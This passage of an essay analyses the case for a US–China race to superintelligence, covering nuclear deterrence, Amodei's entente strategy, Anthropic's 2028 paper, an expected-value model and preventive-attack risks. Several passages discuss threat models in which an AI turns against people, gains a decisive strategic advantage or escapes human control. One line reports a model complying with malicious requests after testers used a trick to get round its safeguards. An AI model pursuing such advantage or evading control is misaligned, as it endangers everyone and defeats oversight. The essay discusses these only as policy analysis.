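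Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could lower that chance by deploying decoys, keeping bombers in the air or hiding weapons in deep caches. It could also move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Qinghai in China, where foreign navies could not hunt them. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the necessary sensor data may be computationally intractable.

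Some countermeasures, however, take years to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated research, an attacker might discover weaknesses faster than the defender could rebuild its forces. This is a problem for Fearon's argument, which assumes that the defender will adapt in time. But decoys and dispersal take much less time than new submarines, and only a few of the defender's weapons need to survive.

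**Missile defence.** An attacker that could not destroy every weapon might try to shoot down the rest. Its AI would have to track each warhead, distinguish it from decoys and guide an interceptor to it. Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. That would require an industrial boom first, so the attacker would probably need a lead of years. As evidence that superior technology can work, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. That rate still lets three missiles through, which is an excellent result against conventional warheads but not against nuclear ones.

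A rival could respond to missile defence by building more missiles, or hypersonic ones that change course unpredictably. It could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon notes that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and thinks a government could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. Worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

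### New weapons and faster growth

Aschenbrenner's case does not depend on any one of these methods. He thinks billions of automated scientists and engineers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His main comparison is with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. In a 100-hour ground war, the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition did not try to take Baghdad. When the United States did overthrow the Iraqi government in 2003, it struggled to control the country.

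New weapons also have to exist in large numbers before they can win a war. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories and production processes, and that armed forces then have to learn to use it. People with conflicting interests make thousands of decisions along the way. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. Robots might shorten that time. Even so, if takeoff happened in software over a few months, it could be over before factories had produced many new weapons.

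The hardest weapons to assess are those that nobody has thought of. Fearon says that if we assume AI could have any ability consistent with physics, there are infinitely many possible threats and no way to protect against them. He prefers to ask what superintelligence could not do. His example is that no AI could predict a general's choice between lines of attack if the general made it by tossing a coin in private. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. It suggests that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

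That is a good reason to be less certain than Fearon, but it does not show that such a weapon is possible, or that whoever leads in AI would find it within a few months. Fearon concedes that highly effective mind control would defeat his argument, but he thinks AI propaganda is more likely to leave people distrustful and divided than to persuade them all of one view.

Economic growth is the slowest route to dominance. Aschenbrenner thinks automated labour could plausibly raise growth to tens of percent a year. An economy growing by 30% a year would be nearly 14 times as large after a decade, while one growing by 5% would be 1.6 times as large. But growth on that scale would need vast numbers of new factories, mines and power stations, and a rival would have years to acquire the same technology. China might even be better placed to use it. Aschenbrenner writes that China added roughly as much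 electricity capacity in the past decade as the United States has in total.

Fearon also does not think that wealth gives a country control over a nuclear power. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has failed to make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He says conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which they bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker.

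This logic applies more to a country's survival than to its influence. Fearon accepts that whoever first exploits AI in battle might seize territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital, and that better targeting could help China attack Taiwan. A lead could also matter without any fighting. If China became as poor relative to America as North Korea is today, it would still be safe from invasion, but it would have little say in how the rest of the world was run. This outcome would fall short of Bostrom's definition, but many hawks would presumably settle for it, and Chinese leaders have good reason to fear it.

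### Dominance without a fast takeoff

Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) argues that a hard takeoff, in which AI quickly grows beyond human control, would be enough to give an AI a decisive advantage, but that an AI could also gain one in a slower takeoff. The AI might need only one offensive ability strong enough to overcome the defences against it. Sotala later also considered a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a global catastrophe but may not allow anyone to rule the world afterwards.

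Sotala writes about an AI that turns against people, and his argument works less well for a government. An AI that had copied itself to many places would have no cities to lose. A government whose AI was far ahead in hacking or biology would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, so that one ability would also have to prevent retaliation.

A country might instead keep a moderate lead for many years and gradually wear its rivals down. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) used historical cases to argue that *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but he later added that he had "made a big mistake" in the original argument. Pimpale thinks slow takeoffs make dominance less likely, because several projects would probably go through them at the same time. Someone who stops believing in a fast takeoff therefore needs another reason to expect the lead to last, such as a durable advantage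 in chips.

### What the winner does next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks supporters of racing how they would use the lead if the United States reached AGI a year or two before China, and why they think a government would carry out their plan. China would then know that AGI was possible, would have strong reasons to hurry and could copy the American work. Gwern believes the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question about their own lead once it was clear that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects.

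The United States could try to coerce China by sabotaging or bombing its AI programme. Mateusz writes that such an attack would be the greatest act of aggression the United States had ever initiated, and that it could start a global war. He doubts that American leaders would order one, since they did not launch a first strike on Moscow in the 1950s or on Pyongyang in the early 2000s. Hacking would kill fewer people and be easier to deny, but China has more and better-trained engineers than Iran had when Stuxnet struck. Even a successful attack might only delay the Chinese programme, in which case the United States would have to keep attacking.

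The United States could offer China a bargain instead. Amodei's entente strategy combines military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI, until rivals conclude that they are better off giving up the contest. Aschenbrenner would use a lead to enforce safety rules, and cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a precedent. It is a limited precedent, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came almost two decades after the first Soviet bomb and let the Soviet Union keep its arsenal. The treaty shows that two rivals can cooperate to restrain other countries, but the United States failed when it tried to restrain the Soviet Union itself through the Baruch Plan. A bargain would also require the United States to give up some of its gains, and China would have to trust the United States to keep its promises once it no longer needed Chinese cooperation.

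If the United States let China build AGI, it could still try to deter China from misusing the technology. The Cold War suggests that deterrence can work, though it also involved an expensive arms race and several nuclear close calls. A country that comes second could also use deterrence, provided the winner's advantage is not decisive.

Gwern suspects that governments would choose the easiest course, which is to stand by while China develops AGI too, or something like it. The United States might have a year of economic growth above 10% before Chinese AGI came into use, and any risks it had taken to win would have gained it only that head start.

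Some people hope the AI itself would suggest a better plan. Gwern calls this "unserious", because advice doesn't help if the leader refuses to carry out the only plans that would work. He may be too dismissive, since a superintelligent AI might invent a cheap and bloodless method that nobody can think of today. But a government deciding how much danger to accept in a race cannot count on that.

It is also unclear who would decide whether to use the advantage. The company that built the AGI might disagree with the government, and officials with such power might distrust one another. Bostrom imagines a group of a hundred people who could take over the world. Sixty of them could shut out the other forty, and thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five. Anyone who feared ending up in the minority would have a reason to oppose using the advantage.

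A hawk can answer Gwern that the point of winning is to stop China from winning, which requires no plan for world domination. If the United States got superintelligence first and then only deterred China, or did nothing, the hawk could accept that result because China would later face an equal it could not dominate. But the hawk must assume that a victorious China could dominate the United States despite the American nuclear arsenal, and would be more willing to accept the consequences of doing so than American leaders were after 1945.

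## The strongest case for racing, premise by premise

The fear of what China would do with a decisive advantage is one part of a longer argument. In full, the argument for racing has six premises:

1. Superintelligence is near.
2. A lead in AI will widen during takeoff.
3. A large lead confers dominance.
4. China can and will reach superintelligence if America holds back.
5. A world led by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would be much worse than one led by the United States.
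6. Racing raises the chance of an American win by more than it raises the chance of disaster.

The conclusion is that the United States should race.

Advocates rarely state all of these premises. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz divides the case into four claims: AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, it would be good for the United States to get that advantage first, the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and trying is its best option even if rivals react badly. He says people usually argue about the last claim and take the others for granted. He also points out that a race can leave both countries worse off, even the winner. Premise 6 therefore has to compare racing with not racing, because the United States could end up stronger than China and still be worse off than if it hadn't raced.

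Three texts make the case best. Aschenbrenner published his chapter of *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. That October, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* set out the entente strategy, a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Anthropic published *2028* in May 2026. The last two are not independent, because Amodei runs Anthropic, but the three texts still differ on how China would catch up, what America should do with a lead, and whether "race" is the right word.

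### How soon, and how decisive

Aschenbrenner expected AGI in about 2027. Amodei dislikes that term and writes about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This is more than AGI but need not be superintelligence. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called it likely if AI kept improving with computing power for another year or two.

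The first premise matters for chip policy as well as for urgency. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. He accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but called that timescale "almost irrelevant". If the critical period comes later than he expects, export controls might hold China back during years that turn out not to matter, and China might have its own advanced chips by the time superintelligence arrives.

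Aschenbrenner and Amodei also differ on takeoff. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive. In 2024 Amodei expected AI to help build better AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than people imagine, because experiments, data and human institutions would limit what extra intelligence could do. By January 2026 he was more worried. *The Adolescence of Technology* warned of a "runaway advantage" for whichever country first used AI to build its successors. If progress keeps speeding up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability, which supports that worry.

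Premise 3 is harder to defend when the rival country has nuclear weapons. Amodei concedes that nuclear deterrence might survive but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. He adds that a country might use surveillance and propaganda to take over others so gradually that there is never a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense.

### How China could get there

In 2024, when many Americans thought chip controls had already put China out of contention, Aschenbrenner expected China to build more than the United States and steal whatever else it needed. China could already make chips of a generation that had been good enough for leading American models a few years before. He estimated that they delivered a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's, but he did not think this would stop a determined government. By his figures, making the chips is only about a tenth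 of the cost of a data centre, so tripling that cost would raise the total by about a fifth. The largest data centres would need around 100 gigawatts of power, and China builds power stations much faster than America does.

He thought America's real advantage was in algorithms. Better methods might soon help as much as a data centre 10 or even 100 times larger, but American companies guarded them so poorly that China could easily steal them. He wrote that the essentials of a new method could be explained in an hour-long phone call. His most urgent recommendation was therefore to tighten security at the AI companies.

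Anthropic emphasizes chips instead. Aschenbrenner had left open how many advanced chips China could make, and quantity has turned out to be a serious problem for Chinese companies. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that the United States and its partners probably made about a hundred times as many. He agreed with Aschenbrenner about electricity, since China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

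If chips matter as much as Anthropic thinks, premise 4 becomes weaker. If China cannot reach superintelligence without American chips, it gives American companies no reason to hurry as long as the export controls hold. Anthropic answers that Chinese companies get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting computing power in other countries and distilling American models. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. On this account, China can reach superintelligence because America lets it, and the natural response is to enforce the controls better.

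Premise 4 also includes the prediction that China *will* build superintelligence if America holds back. The evidence in these texts is mostly about incentives. *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the CCP woke up to AGI, and recommended assuming that it would. Chhabra made a stronger claim, that the CCP seeks "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies. He cited an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in AI. The speech is good evidence that Xi wants China to catch up, but it does not show that he wants to build superintelligence or would continue if the United States stopped.

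Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty does not depend on Chinese ambitions. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a government that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a government could gain that lead by cheating briefly, and each side would expect the other to try. Amodei was slightly more hopeful in his conversation with ChinaTalk. He thought agreements might make things "10% safer", and that truly compelling evidence of danger to every country could change what the two governments were willing to do. By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown.

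### What to do with a lead

Under the entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would use its lead in AI to gain military superiority and pressure its adversaries. It would also offer a share in the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s under its Atoms for Peace programme. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually take the same deal. Amodei hopes the result would be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

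A Chinese leader might view 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed, less favorably than Amodei does. Amodei also hopes that democracies would provide AI services that autocracies could not block, including an assistant that would help dissidents organize against their rulers. According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, the coalition would use the benefits of AI to persuade autocracies to stop competing, and then use AI to defeat their censorship. This is a serious weakness in the plan, because the CCP would have little reason to give up the contest in exchange for technology meant to end its rule.

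Aschenbrenner proposes a bargain the CCP might find easier to accept. Once it was clear that America would win, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs and share the peaceful uses of superintelligence. China would accept limits on dangerous weapons and follow common safety rules. But a promise of non-interference would leave Chinese citizens under the CCP, whose repression is a large part of the case for racing.

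Anthropic wants the United States to have a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. Its paper compares two futures. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops distillation, and China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese data centres then spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

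The paper objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Anthropic expects a continuing contest on four fronts: the quality of models, their use at home, their sale abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval that follows. It considers model quality the most important but thinks a country could lose on that front and still come out ahead by doing better on the others.

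This picture is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's, but it also weakens the case for racing. If there is no finish line, coming second in 2028 is bad but not necessarily final, so America has less reason to accept a large risk to avoid it. In Anthropic's bad scenario, China gains influence over other countries and over the rules for AI, and Chinese hackers threaten American infrastructure, but China does not conquer anyone. The paper still describes 2026 as probably the best chance for American AI to break away, and Anthropic hopes to "lock in" a lead. That urgency depends on something like premise 2, even though the paper's objection to the word "race" weakens premise 3.

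Aschenbrenner and Amodei both value a lead partly because the leader could use some of it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner imagines pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which would be possible with a two-year lead but not a two-month one. Amodei gave ChinaTalk almost the same example, in which a country with a two-year lead uses six months of it to make the technology safe. He said a country can stay ahead by speeding up, which leaves it less time to be careful, or by holding its rival back. He thought America would need to speed up to some extent, but he preferred holding China back because export controls widen the gap without reducing the time available for safety.

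Controlling chips is not racing in the narrow sense, so the best advocates of winning are less committed to racing than the slogan suggests. Their case for chip controls could hold even if their case for hurrying failed.

### Would a world led by the CCP be much worse?

The main argument for premise 5 is that AI could end dictators' dependence on other people to carry out their orders. Dictators now need police officers to make arrests, censors to read messages, and soldiers willing to fire on crowds. Some of these people refuse, and sometimes enough refuse to bring the government down.

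Amodei describes how AI could help a government control its people. An AI that could read all of a country's electronic communications could list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly. Personal AI companions could spend years shaping their users' opinions. Swarms of armed drones could follow individual citizens and would never refuse an order. Aschenbrenner adds near-perfect lie detection and a robotic police force programmed to obey a single leader. He writes that past dictatorships all ended eventually, but one with these tools might not. Permanence matters a great deal to the premise because a bad government that lasts 50 years does much less harm than one that lasts as long as humanity does.

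China has already used simpler versions of some of these tools. In Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs in China live, security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data collection and communications monitoring. Anthropic says this enabled repression on a scale that people alone could not have achieved, and that China's exports of the technology have helped other autocrats suppress dissent. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its Chinese competitors, but independent evidence supports the broad facts about Xinjiang. The UN human rights office found in 2022 that the abuses there may amount to crimes against humanity.

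The CCP's campaign in Xinjiang shows that it is willing to use AI against a large population. The campaign is weaker evidence of how much AI adds to repression, because it also relied on many police officers and camp guards. A hawk could reply that better AI would replace those officers and guards.

It is harder to say how much of this harm an American victory would prevent. China does not need the world's best AI to watch its own citizens. Amodei writes that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. He also worries that the world could divide into autocratic spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with none able to overthrow the others. If China would become a permanent surveillance state even after coming second, preventing that harm is not a reason to race. Amodei answers that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit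 these abuses. But Aschenbrenner proposes offering China non-interference, which would rule out much of what Amodei has in mind.

So premise 5 depends largely on what a dominant China would do to everyone else. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the CCP's intentions and that it might behave responsibly. But he points to the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and the threats against Taiwan, and thinks the record of similar dictatorships makes trust unwise. Both of his examples concern places that the CCP regards as part of China, so they are a poor guide to how it would treat Brazil or France. But a government with a decisive advantage can change its ambitions, and by then nobody could stop it.

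### Whose dominance would be worse

Other countries could not stop a dominant United States either. Mateusz warns that advanced AI could concentrate power in a small group, such as the American government and the companies that built the technology. That power might corrupt them and erode the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

Amodei largely agrees. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he ranks the CCP first among the actors he fears most, democracies with advanced AI second, non-democratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. Democracies normally protect themselves by requiring many people to cooperate before the state can use force at home, but a handful of officials with an army of drones would not need that cooperation. Amodei notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies and that existing law has gaps. For example,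 the American constitution would probably let the government record every conversation held in public. Until now nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out each speaker's loyalties.

Amodei would forbid democratic governments to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and would strengthen oversight of autonomous weapons, perhaps through branches of government other than the executive. These proposals are sensible, but most need legislation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complains that Congress can take several years to act, while AI could go from an amusing toy to powerful AI in the same time. A faster race would leave even less time to pass the laws that are supposed to make an American victory safe.

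Aschenbrenner's defence of American leadership, which does not rest on the superiority of American values, has a related problem. He says he believes in democracy because he does not know which values are right, so he wants institutions that allow experiments and correct mistakes. This argument is attractive, but it applies between countries as well as within them. If one country could overrule all the others, the world would lose an important way of correcting that country's mistakes. Aschenbrenner hopes that America would use its power with restraint and let different values flourish, but his own argument is a reason not to depend on that hope.

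*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* rejects the choice between American and Chinese leadership. It criticizes Amodei for treating countries as competitors and for never mentioning the United Nations, which could regulate AI if the United States supported it. International regulation might well be better than dominance by either country, but the United States and China both have vetoes in the Security Council, so the UN could restrain them only if both agreed. The proposal needs to answer premise 4, and faith in international law does not do that.

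American dominance would be less dangerous than Chinese dominance. The United States has contested elections, independent courts and a press that can criticize the president, and China does not. Those institutions might fail under the strain, but they give an American-led world a better chance of noticing and correcting abuses. A reasonable person can accept premise 5 and still think the gap between American and Chinese dominance is much smaller than the gap between either of them and human extinction. Whether racing makes sense depends on how much smaller it is.

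### Weighing victory against catastrophe

An example with invented numbers shows how the last two premises fit together. In it, an American-led outcome has a value of 1, and a catastrophe, such as human extinction, has a value of 0. A Chinese-led outcome has a value of *u*, between the two. One way to choose *u* is to imagine a gamble that leads to either an American-led world or catastrophe. Someone who would take the gamble over a Chinese-led world only if the chance of an American-led world were above 60% has a *u* of 0.6.

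Suppose that racing brings a 30% chance of catastrophe and restraint a 15% chance. If there is no catastrophe, America wins 80% of the time when it races and 50% of the time when it holds back. The expected values are:

Racing: 0.70 × (0.8 + 0.2*u*) = 0.56 + 0.14*u*

Restraint: 0.85 × (0.5 + 0.5*u*) = 0.425 + 0.425*u*

Racing is better only if *u*, the value of a Chinese-led world relative to an American-led one, is below about 0.47. Someone who puts *u* at 0.2 should race, but someone who puts it at 0.6 should not, even though both prefer an American victory.

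The example also shows a gap in the original argument. Racing raises the overall chance of an American-led outcome by 13.5 percentage points, from 42.5% to 56%, but it raises the chance of catastrophe by 15 points. Premise 6 is therefore false in this example, yet racing is still the right choice for anyone whose *u* is below 0.47, because the two kinds of percentage point differ in value. Racing lowers the chance of a Chinese-led outcome by 28.5 points. Each of those points that moves to an American-led outcome gains 1 − *u*, and each that moves to catastrophe loses *u*. If *u* is 0.2, a point gained is worth four times as much as a point lost, but if *u* is 0.6, it is worth only two-thirds as much. Premise 6 needs to weight the changes in probability by how much is gained or lost per point before comparing them.

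The result is sensitive to how much danger racing adds. With everything else unchanged, the threshold for *u* moves as follows.

| Chance of catastrophe if America races | Racing is better if *u* is below |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.47 |
| 35% | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.18 |
| 45% | 0.05 |

If racing adds no danger, anyone who prefers an American victory should favour it. If the risk from racing is above about 47%, restraint is better even for someone who thinks a Chinese-led world would be as bad as extinction. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. That would be correct if the risk from racing were high enough, but at lower levels of risk, preferences matter a great deal.

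Some people think permanent totalitarianism would be worse than extinction, which makes *u* negative, so they could favour racing at still higher levels of risk. This view is somewhat persuasive if the tyranny would be permanent and worldwide, but much less so if people in most countries would live roughly as they do now, but with more Chinese influence.

The benefit of racing is as uncertain as the danger. If China responded to an American race by speeding up too, racing might raise America's chance of winning from 50% to only 60%. At a 30% risk of catastrophe, restraint would then be slightly better even with *u* at zero, because the chance of an American-led outcome without catastrophe would be 42% with racing and 42.5% without it.

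Doubts about American dominance also change the answer. Someone whose *u* is 0.4 would favour racing in the original example. But if there is a one-in-three chance that American dominance would turn out as badly as Chinese dominance, the average value of an American victory falls to 0.8. A Chinese-led world is then half as good as an American-led one, which is above the threshold of 0.47, so restraint becomes slightly better than racing.

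Hawks can fairly reply that the example treats an AI built in China as no more dangerous than one built in America. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

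Suppose, then, that a victorious Chinese project would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time whatever America did, while the risk from an American project remained 30% with racing and 15% without. Racing would be better for any *u* below 0.75, where *u* is now the value of a Chinese-led world that avoids catastrophe. This is probably the best version of the case for racing, because it appeals even to people who are not especially afraid of the CCP. But the evidence that a Chinese project would be riskier is indirect. Refusing malicious requests protects against misuse by customers, but it is weak evidence that a company could control a superintelligent system, which no company in either country has shown it can do.

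The example also leaves out Amodei's preferred option, export controls and better security. If these raised America's chance of winning to 70% while the risk of catastrophe stayed at 15%, they would be better than both racing and simple restraint for every *u* between 0 and 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests a similar strategy, in which the United States would preserve its advantage in compute, protect its secrets from Chinese spies and compete hard on applications of AI.

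That result assumes the controls would not provoke China into taking more risks, and that American companies would not use a larger lead simply to go faster. It also depends on the size of the lead. Spending six months on safety would leave America 18 months ahead if it had the two-year lead Amodei described, but would put China in front if the lead were only three months.

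## Why the same premises can count against racing

The case for racing relies on the beliefs that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others and that governments understand this well enough to act on it. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would be self-defeating. A rival that expected to be dominated might attack before the leading country finished building superintelligence. If that country succeeded, it might lose control of an AI that could defeat the world's armed forces. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones.

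The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reached a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they later wrote with Matthew Rendall, warns that the United States could lose the race, the race could start a war, and humanity could lose control of AI. The risk of losing is easy to overlook, but at most one country can win, and it may not be the one that wanted the race.

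These arguments suggest that people who accept the hawks' premises have more to fear from a race than they usually admit. How much more depends on further assumptions, which differ for each danger. The arguments do not show that the premises are false.

### The rival's reason to attack

James Fearon, who doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, is better known for the theory of war in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He asked why governments fight when war is costly and a bargain could leave both sides better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it.

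Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100. Today each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each of them 20, so each can expect to get 30 by fighting. An equal split would be much better for both. But one country will soon have superintelligence, after which its rival's chance of winning falls to 5%. The stronger country could then expect to get 75 by fighting (95 minus the cost of 20), so it would never concede more than 25. The weaker country does better to fight now and get 30. The stronger one would promise an equal split to avoid the war, but nobody could make it keep the promise.

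Nuclear weapons change the result. If a war today would do 200 units of damage to each side, fighting is worth −150, and the weaker country should wait even if it expects to end up with nothing. It would attack only if it thought it could keep the war small, or if it considered subjugation worse than destruction. A Lowy Institute commentary argues that deterrence fails when leaders see losing sovereignty as the worse outcome.

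Katzke and Futerman rely mainly on the first case. They think China might try a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories, using hackers, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and hope that fear of escalation would restrain the American response. Their argument therefore holds only if China notices the project in time, can do enough damage to remove the American lead, expects the war to stay limited, and believes that America would abuse its advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives Beijing good reason to believe this last point. They also cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly attacked the leader, although players in a game risk nothing by attacking.

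A country that is falling behind can also steal the leader's work. Katzke and Futerman think this puts the United States in a dilemma. If China can steal American models, the United States gains little by racing, and if it can't, China will be more tempted to attack. But China would have other options, such as hiding or dispersing its nuclear weapons, as Fearon recommends, to make an American lead in AI less threatening.

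Misjudgement could also cause a war by leading both sides to expect to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that governments can count planes and missiles but have no reliable way to measure AI capability. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower dared to strike first. Any state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might begin by secretly degrading a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. They would have a reason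 to do this whether they expected the project to succeed or to get out of control, because either outcome could threaten their survival.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they think governments would need to tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

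An AI project becomes more dangerous gradually, so unlike a missile launch, it gives a rival no obvious point at which to act. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* argues that people will probably recognize only in hindsight the moment when AI becomes decisive. A nervous government would then have a reason to strike early, which is what deterrence is supposed to prevent.

Sabotage might not delay a rival for long either. *Against racing to AGI* points out that attacks on data centres would not stop researchers from improving algorithms or chips, and that a dangerous project might eventually not need a large data centre. If AI companies became very good at resisting hackers and spies, missiles would be the only way left to sabotage them. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system in a particular building could then start a nuclear war. MAIM also cannot deter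 leaders who don't know that their rivals would attack.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that a country can try to avoid being attacked by protecting its facilities, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals, for example by sharing technology. Retaliation works badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes relying on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it.

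### Would anyone really attack?

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash say the absolute probability of such a war is low. They also think a country is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If they are right, Katzke and Futerman may have misidentified the likely attacker. The greater danger would come from the leading country, which might by then be able to attack with less harm to itself.

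*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* shares some of these doubts. It says it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, citing Burdette and Demelash as well as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). History gives this view some support. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, even though China could not yet have responded with nuclear weapons.

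The Cuban missile crisis points the other way, because the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. The triple-risk paper argues that an attack would be more likely if a government could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. On balance, secret sabotage seems fairly likely in a serious race, and open attack seems unlikely. But even a small chance of nuclear war matters, because the choice between racing and restraint can depend on a few percentage points of risk.

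Takeoff hawks also reply that leaders who have no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction until AI is visibly improving itself, and that in a fast takeoff they might then have only weeks to decide what to do. Katzke and Futerman answer that if China's leaders do not yet take superintelligence seriously, they are not racing to build it, so America has no reason to race either.

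Their answer is too hasty, because China's leaders might start taking superintelligence seriously later, and a hawk could want America to be far ahead by then. Chinese companies might also get close to superintelligence for commercial reasons, without much official interest. But the hawks' reply works only as long as Chinese leaders remain sceptical, and hawks make that less likely when they argue in public that superintelligence will bring complete dominance. Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

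Belief in powerful AI may itself be dangerous. The newsletter Import AI drew this lesson from *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a revised version of the RAND working paper. If leaders are more likely to attack when they take powerful AI seriously, people who explain the technology to officials may be raising the risk of an attack. The newsletter's author still leans towards informing officials, and it would be hard to prepare for superintelligence otherwise.

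Sarah Kreps thinks a faster race could make war less likely. In her chapter of the RAND and Perry World House volume, she argues that the main danger is a long period in which governments cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI. A fast and transparent race would shorten that period. But governments that expect the winner to dominate have strong reasons to hide their progress, so a race between takeoff hawks would probably be fast but not transparent. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks competition is already making AI companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves.

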